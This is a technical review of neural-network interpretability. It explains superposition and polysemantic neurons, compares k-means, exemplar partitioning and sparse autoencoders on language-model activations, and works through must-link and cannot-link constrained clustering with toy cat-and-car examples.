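# Finding overlapping features in neural activations with must-link and cannot-link constraints

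## Neurons, features and clusters

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, each produced by a unit called a neuron. Networks would be much easier to interpret if each neuron responded to one recognisable thing, but many neurons do not. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, they found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

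A person who knows nothing about neural networks could look at the images that most strongly activate the cat-and-car neuron, two at a time, and say whether each pair belongs together. They could say that two cat faces do and that a cat face and a radiator grille do not, even though they couldn't say what the neuron is for. A few such answers might help separate the neuron's two meanings.

Constrained clustering is the branch of machine learning that uses answers of this kind. A *must-link* constraint states that two items belong together, a *cannot-link* constraint states that they belong apart, and an algorithm looks for groups that fit both the data and the constraints. *Semi-Supervised Constrained Clustering* (González-Almagro, Peralta and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to the mathematician Frank Harary's 1953 study of graphs of people who like or dislike one another, and the name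 to Kiri Wagstaff and Claire Cardie in 2000. Most of this work assumes that each item has one proper group. That assumption fails for neural networks in two ways, because one neuron can take part in several concepts and one photograph can contain several, such as a cat asleep on the bonnet of a car.

### Features, directions and superposition

A layer's responses form the *activation matrix* H, which has one row per neuron and one column per input. Each column holds the whole layer's response to one input, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. The cat-and-car neuron's row may hold the same large number for a cat face and a car front, in which case that row alone can't distinguish them. The columns for the two inputs may still differ because other neurons also respond.

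The usual account of such neurons comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). The paper models a *feature*, a property of the input that the network represents, as a direction in this space. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A neuron is the direction along one axis, and a feature may or may not line up with it.

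The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues found "any function of the input" too broad. Limiting features to properties that people can understand seemed too narrow, since a network that predicts protein shapes might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has noticed. They tentatively defined a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. It therefore helps to use a separate word, *concept*, for a property that people can recognise, and to treat a concept as the set of inputs that have it. A person who compares pairs of images relies on concepts, and the network may not have a matching feature for each one.

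A space of m dimensions can hold at most m directions at right angles to one another, so a network that represents more features than it has neurons must let some of their directions overlap. This is called *superposition*. It causes interference, meaning that a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up some of the others. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of feature values x into a narrow layer, h = Wx, and reconstruct it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The columns of W are the feature directions, b is a vector of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were absent. When they were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as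 two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. Rare features are seldom active together, so interference causes little error, and the ReLU removes any negative interference when only one feature is active. These were tiny networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what carries over to real networks.

A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated concepts is *polysemantic*. Superposition makes such neurons unavoidable because there are more features than neurons, but a polysemantic neuron does not imply superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of rotating two features, each aligned with its own neuron, by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles, and reversing the rotation restores the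 original alignment.

Bricken and colleagues describe another way a neuron can become polysemantic. Suppose a network has one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different next word. If the neuron fires for the first feature only, the network predicts correctly a quarter of the time and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although nothing is in superposition. Sorting cat images from car images would be useful whichever explanation is true of Inception v1, but it would not show which one is.

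Someone also has to judge whether the concepts are unrelated. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes a neuron for cutlery, which responds to knives, forks and spoons, from a neuron that responds to dice and poetry, but notes that "shared meaning" is so far subjective. Pair statements are subjective too. One annotator may put a knife and a fork together while another keeps them apart, and it is hard to say that either is wrong.

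### Three features in two dimensions

A layer with two neurons and three features is small enough to work through completely. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, according to Elhage and colleagues:

f1 = (1, 0), f2 = (−1/2, 0.87), f3 = (−1/2, −0.87)

Each direction has length one (0.87 is √3/2, rounded) and any two of them stand 120 degrees apart. If every feature is either absent or present at strength one, there are eight possible inputs, and the activation matrix is:

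| Features present | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 |

Both neurons are polysemantic: neuron 1 responds to all three features, and neuron 2 to features 2 and 3 with opposite signs. (Negative responses are possible because the toy model applies its ReLU only at the output.)

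The input with features 1 and 2 has the vector f1 + f2 = (0.5, 0.87). This also has length one and points at 60 degrees, halfway between f1 at 0 and f2 at 120. It lies at distance 1 from both f1 and f2 and at distance 2 from f3. The other two mixtures behave in the same way, so a plot of the columns shows six evenly spaced points on a circle, with nothing to distinguish the pure points from the mixed ones.

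In the last column, all three features are present and cancel out. The first coordinate is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 and the second is 0 + 0.87 − 0.87 = 0. An input with all three features therefore gives the same vector as an input with none, and, as Shi and colleagues point out, no decoder can tell the two apart. Adding equal amounts of all three features never changes the vector, so feature 1 alone also gives the same vector as feature 1 at double strength with features 2 and 3 at single strength. We can prefer the simpler reading only if we assume that few features are active at once.

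A person looking at the pictures can easily tell one with all three features from one with none. A pair statement can therefore carry information that the vector lacks, but only about the pictures it covers. The vector for the next picture with all three features will again be zero, so no rule that uses only this vector can distinguish that picture from one with none.

### Clustering, with and without overlap

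Clustering sorts items into groups of similar ones without labels. The best-known method is k-means, a name that goes back to James MacQueen in 1967, although *Breathing K-Means* (2020) notes that people normally use it for an algorithm of Stuart Lloyd's:

1. Choose k starting centres.
2. Assign each item to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of its items.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

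The procedure always comes to a stop, but the quality of the result can vary enormously with the starting centres.

Suppose the algorithm clusters four columns of the table, the three pure inputs and the mixture of features 1 and 2, with centres starting at f1, f2 and f3. The mixture is at distance 1 from both the first and second centres. If it is assigned to the first, that centre moves to (0.75, 0.43), the average of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87). The mixture is now closer to this centre than to any other, so the algorithm stops. The centre points 30 degrees away from feature 1, and the second cluster is missing an input that contains feature 2. The error is smaller when mixtures are rarer, shrinking to about five degrees with nine pure inputs for feature 1 instead of one.

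K-means fails on the mixture because it returns a *partition*, in which every item belongs to exactly one cluster. *Overlapping clustering* allows an item to belong to several. Ben N'Cir, Essoussi and Bertrand (2012), in *Overlapping clustering based on kernel similarity metric*, give the example of the film *Aliens*, which belongs fully to the action, horror and science fiction genres. Fuzzy clustering would instead give it a degree of membership in each. Huleihel, Mazumdar and colleagues (2019), in *Same-Cluster Querying for Overlapping Clusters*, group a blue whale with a grizzly bear as mammals and with a tiger shark as marine life. They answer yes to "do these two belong to the same cluster?" if the pair shares at least one cluster.

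If clusters can overlap, the input at (0.5, 0.87) can belong to both cluster 1 and cluster 2. However, two sets of features can still explain the six points on the circle. They are the intended features, f1, f2 and f3, and their opposites, (−1, 0), (0.5, −0.87) and (0.5, 0.87). With the opposite set, the input at (1, 0) is a mixture of the last two features. Both sets need at most two active features for any of the six points, so we can't choose between them by preferring few active features unless we know that pure inputs outnumber mixtures.

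In this example, one correct statement about a pair of inputs can distinguish the two explanations, if the pair is well chosen and the person's concepts match the network's features. Suppose a person says that the inputs at (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87) have nothing in common. This cannot-link fits the intended explanation, in which one input has only feature 1 and the other only feature 2. It rules out the rival explanation, in which both inputs contain the feature (0.5, 0.87). A must-link between (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87) would not have helped, because those two inputs share a feature under either explanation.

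Researchers who study activations more often use *sparse autoencoders* or *probes*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation vector from a few active units out of a large set. A probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict one concept from the activations. Pair statements fall between the two because they use human judgement but don't require anyone to name the concept.

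### What has been tried

No published study seems to use must-link and cannot-link constraints to recover overlapping features from a trained network's activations. No preprint appears to have done so by December 2026, though there may be a paper elsewhere. González-Almagro and colleagues reviewed 307 constrained clustering methods. The applications they list range from sorting documents to finding traffic lanes in GPS data, and none involves interpreting a network's activations. Existing work has only some of the elements of this approach.

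Several methods split a polysemantic neuron by clustering, without human answers. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) runs k-means on the images that most activate a neuron, using the distances between their activation vectors. *PURE* (2024) instead groups responses by which units lower in the network contributed to them, dividing one neuron of an image classifier into two virtual neurons. *DUNE* (2026) also uses these contributions but replaces k-means with HDBSCAN, which determines the number of clusters automatically and leaves doubtful points unassigned. *NeuronScope* (2026) applies HDBSCAN to the pieces of text that activate a neuron in a Llama language model. All of these methods put each input in at most one cluster, so the image of the cat on the bonnet can't be in both the cat cluster and the car cluster.

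Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, used k-means to cluster the activations of a whole layer of 256 neurons. The directions it found scored as more interpretable than single neurons or the units of a sparse autoencoder. A direction's score is the average similarity, as measured by another network, between the five images that activate it most strongly. Pairwise comparison is therefore used only to evaluate the directions after clustering. The score may also favor k-means, which looks for tight groups.

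The nearest work on constraints is about social and commercial networks. In *Semi-Supervised Overlapping Community Finding based on Label Propagation with Pairwise Constraints*, Alghamdi and Greene (2018) let each member belong to several communities, and knew of no earlier work that combined such overlap with pairwise constraints. With constraints on 5% of all pairs, their method beat the competing algorithms on 90% of their synthetic networks. This is encouraging, but 5% of all pairs in a network of 1,000 members is about 25,000 constraints. *IPBC* (2026) uses a user's must-links and cannot-links to pull points together or push them apart in a two-dimensional picture of complex data, and then looks for groups that do not overlap.

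Other studies use comparisons to find factors that can overlap, but they address different problems. In Chen and Batmanghelich (2019), *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement by Pairwise Similarities*, users say whether two items are alike in some respect, and their answers are used to train a new network rather than interpret an existing one. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) interprets an existing network using text pairs such as "grandpa" and "grandma". These pairs show what changes when a concept changes, but they aren't labelled by whether the two texts belong together. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) is closer to full supervision and fixes the list of concepts in advance.

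A last group of studies uses a task of picking the odd one out of three objects, which also identifies the two that belong together. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) derives 35 dimensions from 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 objects, and an object can score on several of them. These choices reflect how people see the objects and involve no network activations. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) applies the same task to an image network by computing 20 million choices from its activations. Those choices therefore cannot add information that the activations lack, such as the difference between a full input and an empty one.

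## What can be clustered: neurons, inputs or learned directions

"Clustering activations" can mean grouping neurons (the rows of the activation matrix), inputs (its columns), or the feature directions that a sparse autoencoder or similar method has learned from the matrix. Overlap means something different in each case, and so does a person's statement that two items belong together.

### One matrix, three problems

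Suppose a layer of four neurons represents three features: tabby cat, Siamese cat and car. Five pictures give this activation matrix:

| | Tabby | Siamese | Car | Tabby on a car | Siamese on a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Neuron 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The feature directions are (2, 1, 0, 1) for the tabby, (2, 1, 0, 0) for the Siamese and (0, 1, 2, 0) for the car. Each column is the sum of the directions of the things in its picture, so the column for the tabby on a car is (2, 2, 2, 1). Neuron 2 is polysemantic, but nothing is in superposition because there are four neurons for three features.

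Clustering the rows groups neurons that respond to the same pictures. Neuron 1 responds to cats, neuron 3 to cars and neuron 4 to tabbies. The row for neuron 2 is the average of the rows for neurons 1 and 3, so it is equally far from both, and a partition has to group it with one or the other arbitrarily. If clusters can overlap, neuron 2 can belong to both a cat cluster with neurons 1 and 4 and a car cluster with neuron 3. Overlap here means that one neuron responds to several concepts.

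The result also depends on how the algorithm measures similarity. By ordinary distance, neuron 4 is closer to neuron 2 than to neuron 1, mainly because neuron 4 responds weakly and neuron 1 strongly. *Cosine similarity* depends only on the directions of two vectors, not their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. By this measure, neuron 4 is closest to neuron 1 (0.71, against 0.64 for neuron 2), which is what someone looking for cat neurons would want.

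Clustering the columns groups pictures. The best two-cluster k-means solution puts the plain tabby and Siamese in one cluster and the other three pictures in the other, so the cat cluster is missing two of the four pictures with cats. With three clusters, k-means separates cats, cars and cats on cars. Overlapping clusters could put all four pictures with cats in one cluster and all three with cars in another, with the two mixed pictures in both. Overlap here means that one input expresses several concepts.

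The third problem is to cluster the learned directions. The tabby and Siamese directions have a cosine similarity of 0.91, while the car direction's similarities to them are 0.18 and 0.20, so the two cat directions form a family that excludes the car. This groups features that another method has already found, and it doesn't show which pictures contain a cat. If families can overlap, the tabby feature could belong with both cats and striped things.

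*Metric Learning Encoding Models* (2024) gives an example of the first problem in a real language model. It ran k-means on the 768 units of each layer and looked at which grammatical features mattered most to each cluster. In the first three layers, one of two clusters specialised in the difference between questions and statements. Clusters for the subject and for tense appeared in layers 4 and 5, but layers 6 to 12 again had only two clusters, one for questions and statements and one catch-all. If many units serve several features, we would expect a partition to put them in a catch-all cluster because no other cluster fits them better, but the catch-all could equally contain units that have little to do with the grammar tested.

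### What a person can compare

Pictures are the easiest items for a person to compare. Anyone can see that the pictures of the plain tabby and the Siamese on a car both show a cat. Text takes more care because a column usually records the response to one *token*, a word or piece of a word, in its context. The annotator has to see the passage with the token marked and judge the token's role in it. For example, two passages about medicine may use the word "in" in different grammatical roles.

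People can judge a neuron only by looking at inputs that excite it, and the choice of inputs can change their judgement. The two pictures that most excite neuron 2 both show a cat on a car. Someone who sees only those can't tell whether the neuron responds to cats, cars or the combination, and has no good basis for saying whether it belongs with neuron 1. Showing more pictures would help, but then the person is judging pictures and combining those judgements into one statement about neurons. It would be simpler to record the judgements about the pictures.

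The same applies to a learned direction, except that a language model has often written a description of it. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents a browser for the 36,864 latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on a small language model, SmolLM2. GPT5-mini wrote a short explanation of each latent by summarising the 16 contexts that activated it most, and the browser groups latents whose explanations have similar meanings. One latent responds to the ends of sentences and another to a range of sentence-boundary markers, and most people who read the descriptions would probably group the two. But the browser doesn't compare the directions themselves, so two latents with similar explanations may point in quite different directions.

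To recover features, it therefore seems best to ask people about pairs of inputs, which they can judge without first deciding what a neuron or latent does.

### K-means as a dictionary with one entry per input

K-means and sparse autoencoders both approximate the activation matrix as a product, H ≈ DX. Each column of D, the *dictionary*, is a direction, and each column of X is a code that gives the amount of each direction to use for one input. If the dictionary consists of the three feature directions (tabby, Siamese and car), the code for the tabby on a car is (1, 0, 1).

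In k-means the columns of D are the cluster centres, and each code contains a single one and otherwise zeros. *SCoCCA* (2026) uses k-means in exactly this way as a baseline for finding concepts in image embeddings. The two alternating steps of the algorithm follow from minimising the squared error of H ≈ DX under this restriction:

- If D is fixed, the best code for an input points to the nearest centre, because any other choice leaves a larger error.
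- If X is fixed, the best centre is the average of the inputs that point to it, because the average minimises the sum of squared distances.

A sparse autoencoder allows several active entries, each with its own strength, whereas k-means allows only one and fixes its strength at one. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) treats the main methods for extracting concepts from image networks as forms of dictionary learning. K-means gives the sparsest codes, principal component analysis gives dense ones, and non-negative matrix factorisation falls in between.

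Because of this restriction, k-means needs many centres when concepts combine freely. The example has three features, but k-means needs five centres to rebuild the five columns exactly, one for each picture. If m concepts can each be present or absent independently, they have 2^m possible combinations. A dictionary whose entries can be added together needs only m directions to rebuild all of them, while k-means needs a centre for each different vector. With 20 concepts, the dictionary needs 20 directions and k-means needs 1,048,576 centres.

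This is the worst case. If the concepts never occur together, m centres are enough, with perhaps one more for "none". Some combinations may also produce the same vector, as the full and empty inputs did in the triangle of the previous section. Sparsity also reduces the number of combinations, but still leaves many more combinations than concepts. With 100 concepts and at most two present at a time, there are 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 combinations.

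*Representation Learning* (2012), a review, makes the same argument by counting parameters. Methods that assign each input to one cluster need a number of parameters proportional to the number of regions they distinguish. Codes with k active entries can distinguish up to 2^k regions with far fewer parameters. Allowing partial memberships, as in fuzzy clustering, narrows the gap only slightly, and it remains exponential.

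The review also mentions *multi-clustering*, in which several clusterings run in parallel. One clustering could divide the pictures by whether they contain a cat and another by whether they contain a car, so that m two-way clusterings cover all 2^m combinations with only 2m centres. But nothing in k-means makes each clustering divide the same pictures differently. That requires an extra constraint, which people's statements about pairs of pictures might provide.

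### What clustering finds in language models

Despite this limitation, clustering the columns of H finds groups that people can recognise. The most thorough recent test is by Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The method builds its clusters in a single pass through a stream of activations:

1. Take a sample of activation vectors, subtract their common centre from each and scale the results to length one.
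2. Measure the cosine distances between pairs in the sample and choose a threshold, such as the distance that only 1% of pairs fall below.
3. Treat each new activation in the same way. If it is within the threshold of an existing *exemplar*, add it to the region of the nearest one. If not, make it the exemplar of a new region.
4. Stop when a whole batch of activations (16,384 in the main experiments) produces no new region.

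The method doesn't require choosing the number of regions in advance, and each exemplar is a real activation that stays fixed. Rumbelow avoided moving centres because they often drifted towards the overall average and absorbed most of the stream. However, the regions depend on the order in which the activations arrive. Rumbelow rebuilt the regions with five different orders and matched them by the cosine similarity of their averages. The fifth of regions with the method's highest reliability ratings had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.83, and the fifth with the lowest had 0.59 to 0.62.

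A simplified version with ordinary distance can be applied to the cat and car pictures. With a threshold of 1.5 and the pictures in the order of the table, the tabby starts a region and the Siamese joins it. The car starts a second region, and the tabby on a car starts a third, which the Siamese on a car then joins. These are the same three groups that k-means found. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 produces five regions, but no threshold produces a region with all the pictures of cats and no others.

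Rumbelow tested the regions on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in text. It has 500 concepts, such as "references to debugging processes and tools", with 144 labelled texts each for choosing or training a detector and 72 more for testing it. The score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. These are the average scores on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it, a small language model from Google:

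| Detector | Use of the labelled texts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The autoencoder latent paired with the concept | None | 0.755 |
| Best autoencoder latent | Choosing among about 16,000 latents | 0.911 |
| Classifier based on the words alone | Training | 0.931 |
| Best region from Exemplar Partitioning | Choosing among 5,796 regions | 0.937 |
| Probe | Training | 0.946 |

The fair comparison is between Rumbelow's method at 0.937 and the sparse autoencoder at 0.911, because both use the labels to pick the best candidate. The margin is small, but Rumbelow's method built its regions from 3.6 million tokens, while the autoencoder trained on about 4 billion. The concepts also come from automatic descriptions of the autoencoder's latents, which should have helped the autoencoder if anything.

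A high score on AxBench is weak evidence that a method has found what the network represents, because the classifier that uses only words comes within 0.006 of the best region without access to the network's activations. The test also doesn't really use the partition, because it scores a text by the highest cosine similarity between any of its tokens and the average of the chosen region, which treats the average as a direction. A text can therefore score highly for many regions at once, although each token belongs to only one.

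The score falls from 0.937 to 0.832 if the region is represented by its exemplar instead of its average. The exemplar is a single activation, so it contains everything present in one input, while an average over many inputs retains what they share.

Rumbelow also compared the regions with the latents of a sparse autoencoder at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. He took up to 100 of the highest-scoring tokens for each region's average and for each latent, and counted a strong match if more than half of them coincided. With 203 coarse regions, about one region in five had a strong match. With 20,295 fine regions, 11% did, and those regions matched only 7% of the latents. The two methods therefore describe the layer in largely different ways, although Rumbelow notes that low overlap doesn't prove that either misses concepts the other finds.

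A further experiment tested how much of the information in the activations the regions retain. A linear classifier predicted properties of a text, such as its topic or language, from the share of the text's tokens in each region. Its accuracy was 0.786 with 203 regions and about 0.87 with 20,295, compared with 0.959 for a classifier given the full activations. The hundredfold increase in regions closed about half of the gap, which is roughly what one would expect if new regions mostly represent new combinations of features.

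Rumbelow gives an example of the same problem, in which the activation at a colour word contains a strong feature for the colour, a weaker one for the language of the sentence and a still weaker one for grammar. Coarse regions separate the colours, finer regions split each colour by language, and even finer ones split those by grammatical role. The number of regions multiplies at each step, and no region represents a language, such as French, independently of colour.

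A small experiment supports this. It used 300 prompts, each containing a number and two different colours out of red, blue and yellow. Coarse clustering produced three regions, one for each final colour. Finer clustering produced six, one for each ordered pair, and none for a background colour alone. With three regions, however, the second-nearest region always corresponded to the background colour and the farthest to the missing colour. The distances therefore contained information about the overlap that assignment to a single region discarded. An overlapping method might use this information, at least when the features are as clear as they are here.

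### Coherent clusters and explained variance

Ordinary k-means also produces recognisable groups. A 2026 experiment applied it to a million activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba. The experiment started with 64 clusters and repeatedly split them in two to reach 2,048. Some of the first 64 already corresponded to categories such as verbs, place names or biomedical terms.

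The test for this gave another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two sets of 20 short passages, one drawn from a single cluster and the other with one passage from each of 20 other clusters. Gemini identified the single-cluster set about 97% of the time. In the same test on a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 latents, it identified the single-latent set about 79% of the time.

Clusters had far more candidate passages than latents, which badly confounds the comparison. With 64 clusters, the 20 passages for each cluster were the nearest to its centre out of about 161,000 candidates, or the top 0.01%. Each latent had only about 39 candidates, so its 20 "best" passages were about half of everything that activated it and included many weak responses. Even with 2,048 clusters, each cluster would have about 5,000 candidates. A fair test would take the same fraction of candidates for clusters and latents.

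A broad cluster can also pass the test easily. Twenty passages that all highlight a verb look coherent beside twenty unrelated ones, whether or not the network represents verbs as a single category. The test shows only that a cluster's central members have something in common. The same concept may also occur in many other clusters, as sometimes happened in this experiment. The word "in", for example, had separate clusters for uses after a verb, in medical contexts and at the start of a sentence.

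K-means and sparse autoencoders can also be compared by *explained variance*, the share of the activations' spread around their average that a method reproduces. In a 2025 experiment on the small language model Pythia-70M, k-means with about 4,000 or 16,000 centres explained 72 to 87% of the variance. Sparse autoencoders often explain over 90%, but they use many latents for each input, while k-means uses one centre. In a second run, on GPT-2, k-means explained about 87% and an autoencoder with 32 active latents explained about 95%.

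These figures are weak evidence of whether either method finds features. In a tentative, unchecked run, k-means explained 70 to 85% of the variance in random data, about as much as in real activations. The cat and car matrix shows the same problem without relying on unchecked code. Its total squared spread is 10.4, and dividing the pictures into cats, cars and cats on cars leaves an error of 1. The three clusters therefore explain 90% of the variance, even though two of the four cat pictures are outside the cat cluster and two of the three car pictures are outside the car cluster.

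### Families of learned directions

Clustering directions avoids some of these difficulties, because a sparse autoencoder has already separated the mixed inputs. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) clusters directions rather than token activations because directions show which latents contribute to similar parts of the activation space and may therefore jointly describe one underlying variable.

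*HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters* uses HDBSCAN, which leaves doubtful items unassigned, to cluster the directions (latents) of autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. One cluster contained 17 latents for compass directions: four for north, four for south, three for east, five for west and one for northeast. Another contained days of the week and the word "yesterday", and a third contained different uses of the word "side". But the algorithm left more than 90% of the latents unassigned in every layer of Gemma-2-2B, and it assigned only about 35% in the best layer of GPT-2 Small. The examples are real families, but they don't show that most latents belong to one.

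A cooking cluster from the same study shows why people might struggle to judge pairs of latents. The automatic explanations for five of its 11 latents didn't mention food. One described punctuation and another specific numbers, presumably because recipes are full of both. A person who read only the explanations would keep the punctuation latent apart from the olive oil latent. Someone who also read the contexts would see that both latents are active in recipes, but it still isn't obvious that they belong in the same cluster.

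The compass cluster has the same problem as the knife and fork, because north and south belong together as compass directions but apart as opposites. The 17 latents could reasonably be grouped into one family or into four, with northeast in two of the four, so an annotator needs to know which level of detail the question is about.

Similar directions may also be fragments of one feature. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) clustered the directions of published autoencoders and counted how many dimensions were needed to capture 80% of the variance in each cluster. The typical cluster had 2.18 latents per dimension in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral-7B. Ten directions at right angles would give 1.25 by this measure, since eight of them account for 80% of the variance, so the Mistral figure is only moderately higher than for unrelated directions.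 Still, the results suggest that an autoencoder sometimes splits one multidimensional structure into more latents than it has dimensions. A must-link between two such latents could then mean that they are parts of the same feature rather than two related features.

Levinson tested whether a cluster of directions works as a unit. Levinson first divided 16,384 directions from an autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B into 512 or 768 clusters, using a version of k-means that fits a flat subspace to each cluster instead of a centre. Levinson then looked for clusters whose combined activity formed a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, where each corner stands for one state and the points between them are mixtures. One cluster of six directions seemed to represent grammatical person, with corners for the first, second and third person.

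Thirteen groups had a suitable shape. If a group represents a mixture, the position within the shape should predict the next token better than any single latent in the group. Five of the thirteen passed this test on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of three comparison groups of randomly chosen latents did. The clustering therefore did better than random grouping, but the other eight groups failed despite their shape, so similar directions are only preliminary evidence that latents belong together.

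### When a concept is split across clusters

A coherent cluster may not contain a whole concept. In a comment on Exemplar Partitioning, Riya Tyagi gave the example of one region for happiness with yellow and sunshine, and another for happiness with delicious and tasty. Both regions separate happiness from sadness, but the concept of happiness is split between them.

Tyagi's standard is that the region should contain every activation that expresses the concept and no others. These two requirements are often called *coverage* and *purity*, and clustering tends to do better on purity. In the cat and car pictures, the cluster of plain cats and the cluster of cats on cars both have perfect purity for the concept "cat", since every picture in them has a cat, but each covers only half of the cat pictures.

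The experiments above mostly measure purity or something close to it. The judge of the Qwen clusters saw only passages near the centre of a cluster, not passages on the same subject that had ended up elsewhere. AxBench penalises a detector for missing texts that contain the concept, but the score is based on similarity to a region's average, so it doesn't show how many of those texts belong to the region. Tyagi also points out that it reports only the best region for each concept, which shows that a good region exists but not that a typical region is good.

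The network may have two separate representations of happiness, in which case two regions would be the correct answer. Tyagi accepts this possibility, and whether human concepts are the right standard is a separate question. But separate representations can't explain every split. In the cat and car example, the tabby has the same direction in both pictures that contain it, and clustering still separates the pictures because one also has a car.

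Tyagi suggested keeping the exemplars farther apart, so that each activation is close to at most one of them. That would reduce the number of near-duplicate regions, but each activation would still be assigned to a single region. This would be true even for a text that fits more than one, such as a text about a happy person eating something delicious in the sunshine.

Pair statements supply the missing information. A must-link between the plain tabby and the tabby on a car means that two pictures from different clusters share a concept. But if each picture can belong to only one cluster, the algorithm can satisfy the must-link only by putting both pictures in the same cluster. A second, equally correct must-link between the tabby on a car and the plain car then forces all three pictures into one cluster, although the plain tabby and the plain car have nothing in common.

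## Must-link and cannot-link when each item has one cluster

The plain tabby and the plain car merge because of the classical definition of a must-link. *Constrained K-means Clustering with Background Knowledge* (Wagstaff, Cardie and colleagues, 2001) assumes that each item has exactly one cluster, and defines "together" as in the same cluster and "apart" as in different clusters. This assumption is reasonable for pictures with a single subject, and it lets us infer constraints on many pairs from a few statements.

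### What follows from five statements

If each item has one cluster, "in the same cluster as" is an equivalence relation. In particular, if a shares a cluster with b, and b shares one with c, then a shares one with c. Must-links therefore sort the items into groups, and all the items in a group must be in the same cluster. If a cannot-link connects items from two different groups, no item in one group can share a cluster with any item in the other.

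Suppose a person looks at six pictures, a to f, and makes five statements:

- Must-link: a and b, b and c, d and e.
- Cannot-link: c and d, e and f.

The must-links form the groups {a, b, c} and {d, e}, leaving f on its own. They also imply a must-link between a and c, for a total of four. The cannot-link between c and d separates every member of the first group from every member of the second, which determines six more pairs. The cannot-link between e and f separates f from both d and e, which determines another two. The five constraints therefore determine 12 of the 15 pairs, leaving only the pairs of f with a, b and c. If there are exactly two clusters, f must be in the same cluster as a, b and c, so those pairs are determined too.

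Each constraint determines more pairs, on average, when the groups are larger. Linking s items into one group takes s − 1 must-links and determines all s(s − 1)/2 pairs among them. One cannot-link between groups of s and t items then determines the s × t pairs between them. With ten pictures of one subject and ten of another, 19 well-chosen constraints determine all 190 pairs.

Mistakes spread in the same way. If the person wrongly must-links c and d, the first five pictures become one group, and all six pairs between {a, b, c} and {d, e} are wrongly linked.

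### Assigning items without breaking a constraint

COP-KMeans, by Wagstaff and colleagues, changes only the assignment step of k-means. It first works out every constraint that follows from the stated ones. It then assigns each item in turn to the nearest cluster where the item breaks no constraint with those already placed. If no such cluster exists, the algorithm stops and returns no clustering.

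To test it, Wagstaff and colleagues drew random pairs from labelled datasets and turned the labels into constraints. They measured accuracy with the *Rand index*, the share of all pairs on which two partitions agree. On a soybean dataset with 47 items and four classes, 100 constraints raised accuracy from 87% to 99%. Accuracy also reached 98% on held-out items that no constraint affected, so the constraints had improved the clustering beyond the items they covered. On tic-tac-toe boards, 500 constraints raised overall accuracy from 51% to 92%, but accuracy on held-out boards rose only to 56%. Whether a board is a win depends on how its squares relate to one another, and constraints on pairs of boards don't capture this. Held-out accuracy matters more for recovering features, because a feature should also apply to inputs that nobody has compared.

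Constraints greatly improved k-means at finding traffic lanes in GPS data. Must-links joined points from one car's pass along a road without a lane change, and cannot-links separated points at least four metres apart across the road. Average accuracy over 20 stretches of road was 58.0% for k-means alone, 50.4% for the constraints alone and 98.6% for the two together. K-means looks for compact clusters, but lanes are long and thin, so the constraints supplied information about lane shape that the algorithm lacked.

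COP-KMeans can also fail when a valid answer exists. Suppose three pictures lie on a line, with x at 0, y at 4 and z at 10, and the two clusters are centred at 0 and 10. A person has said that y must be in a different cluster from both x and z. If the algorithm places x and z first, they go to different clusters and y can't join either. The valid answer is to put x and z together and leave y alone, and the algorithm finds it if it starts with y.

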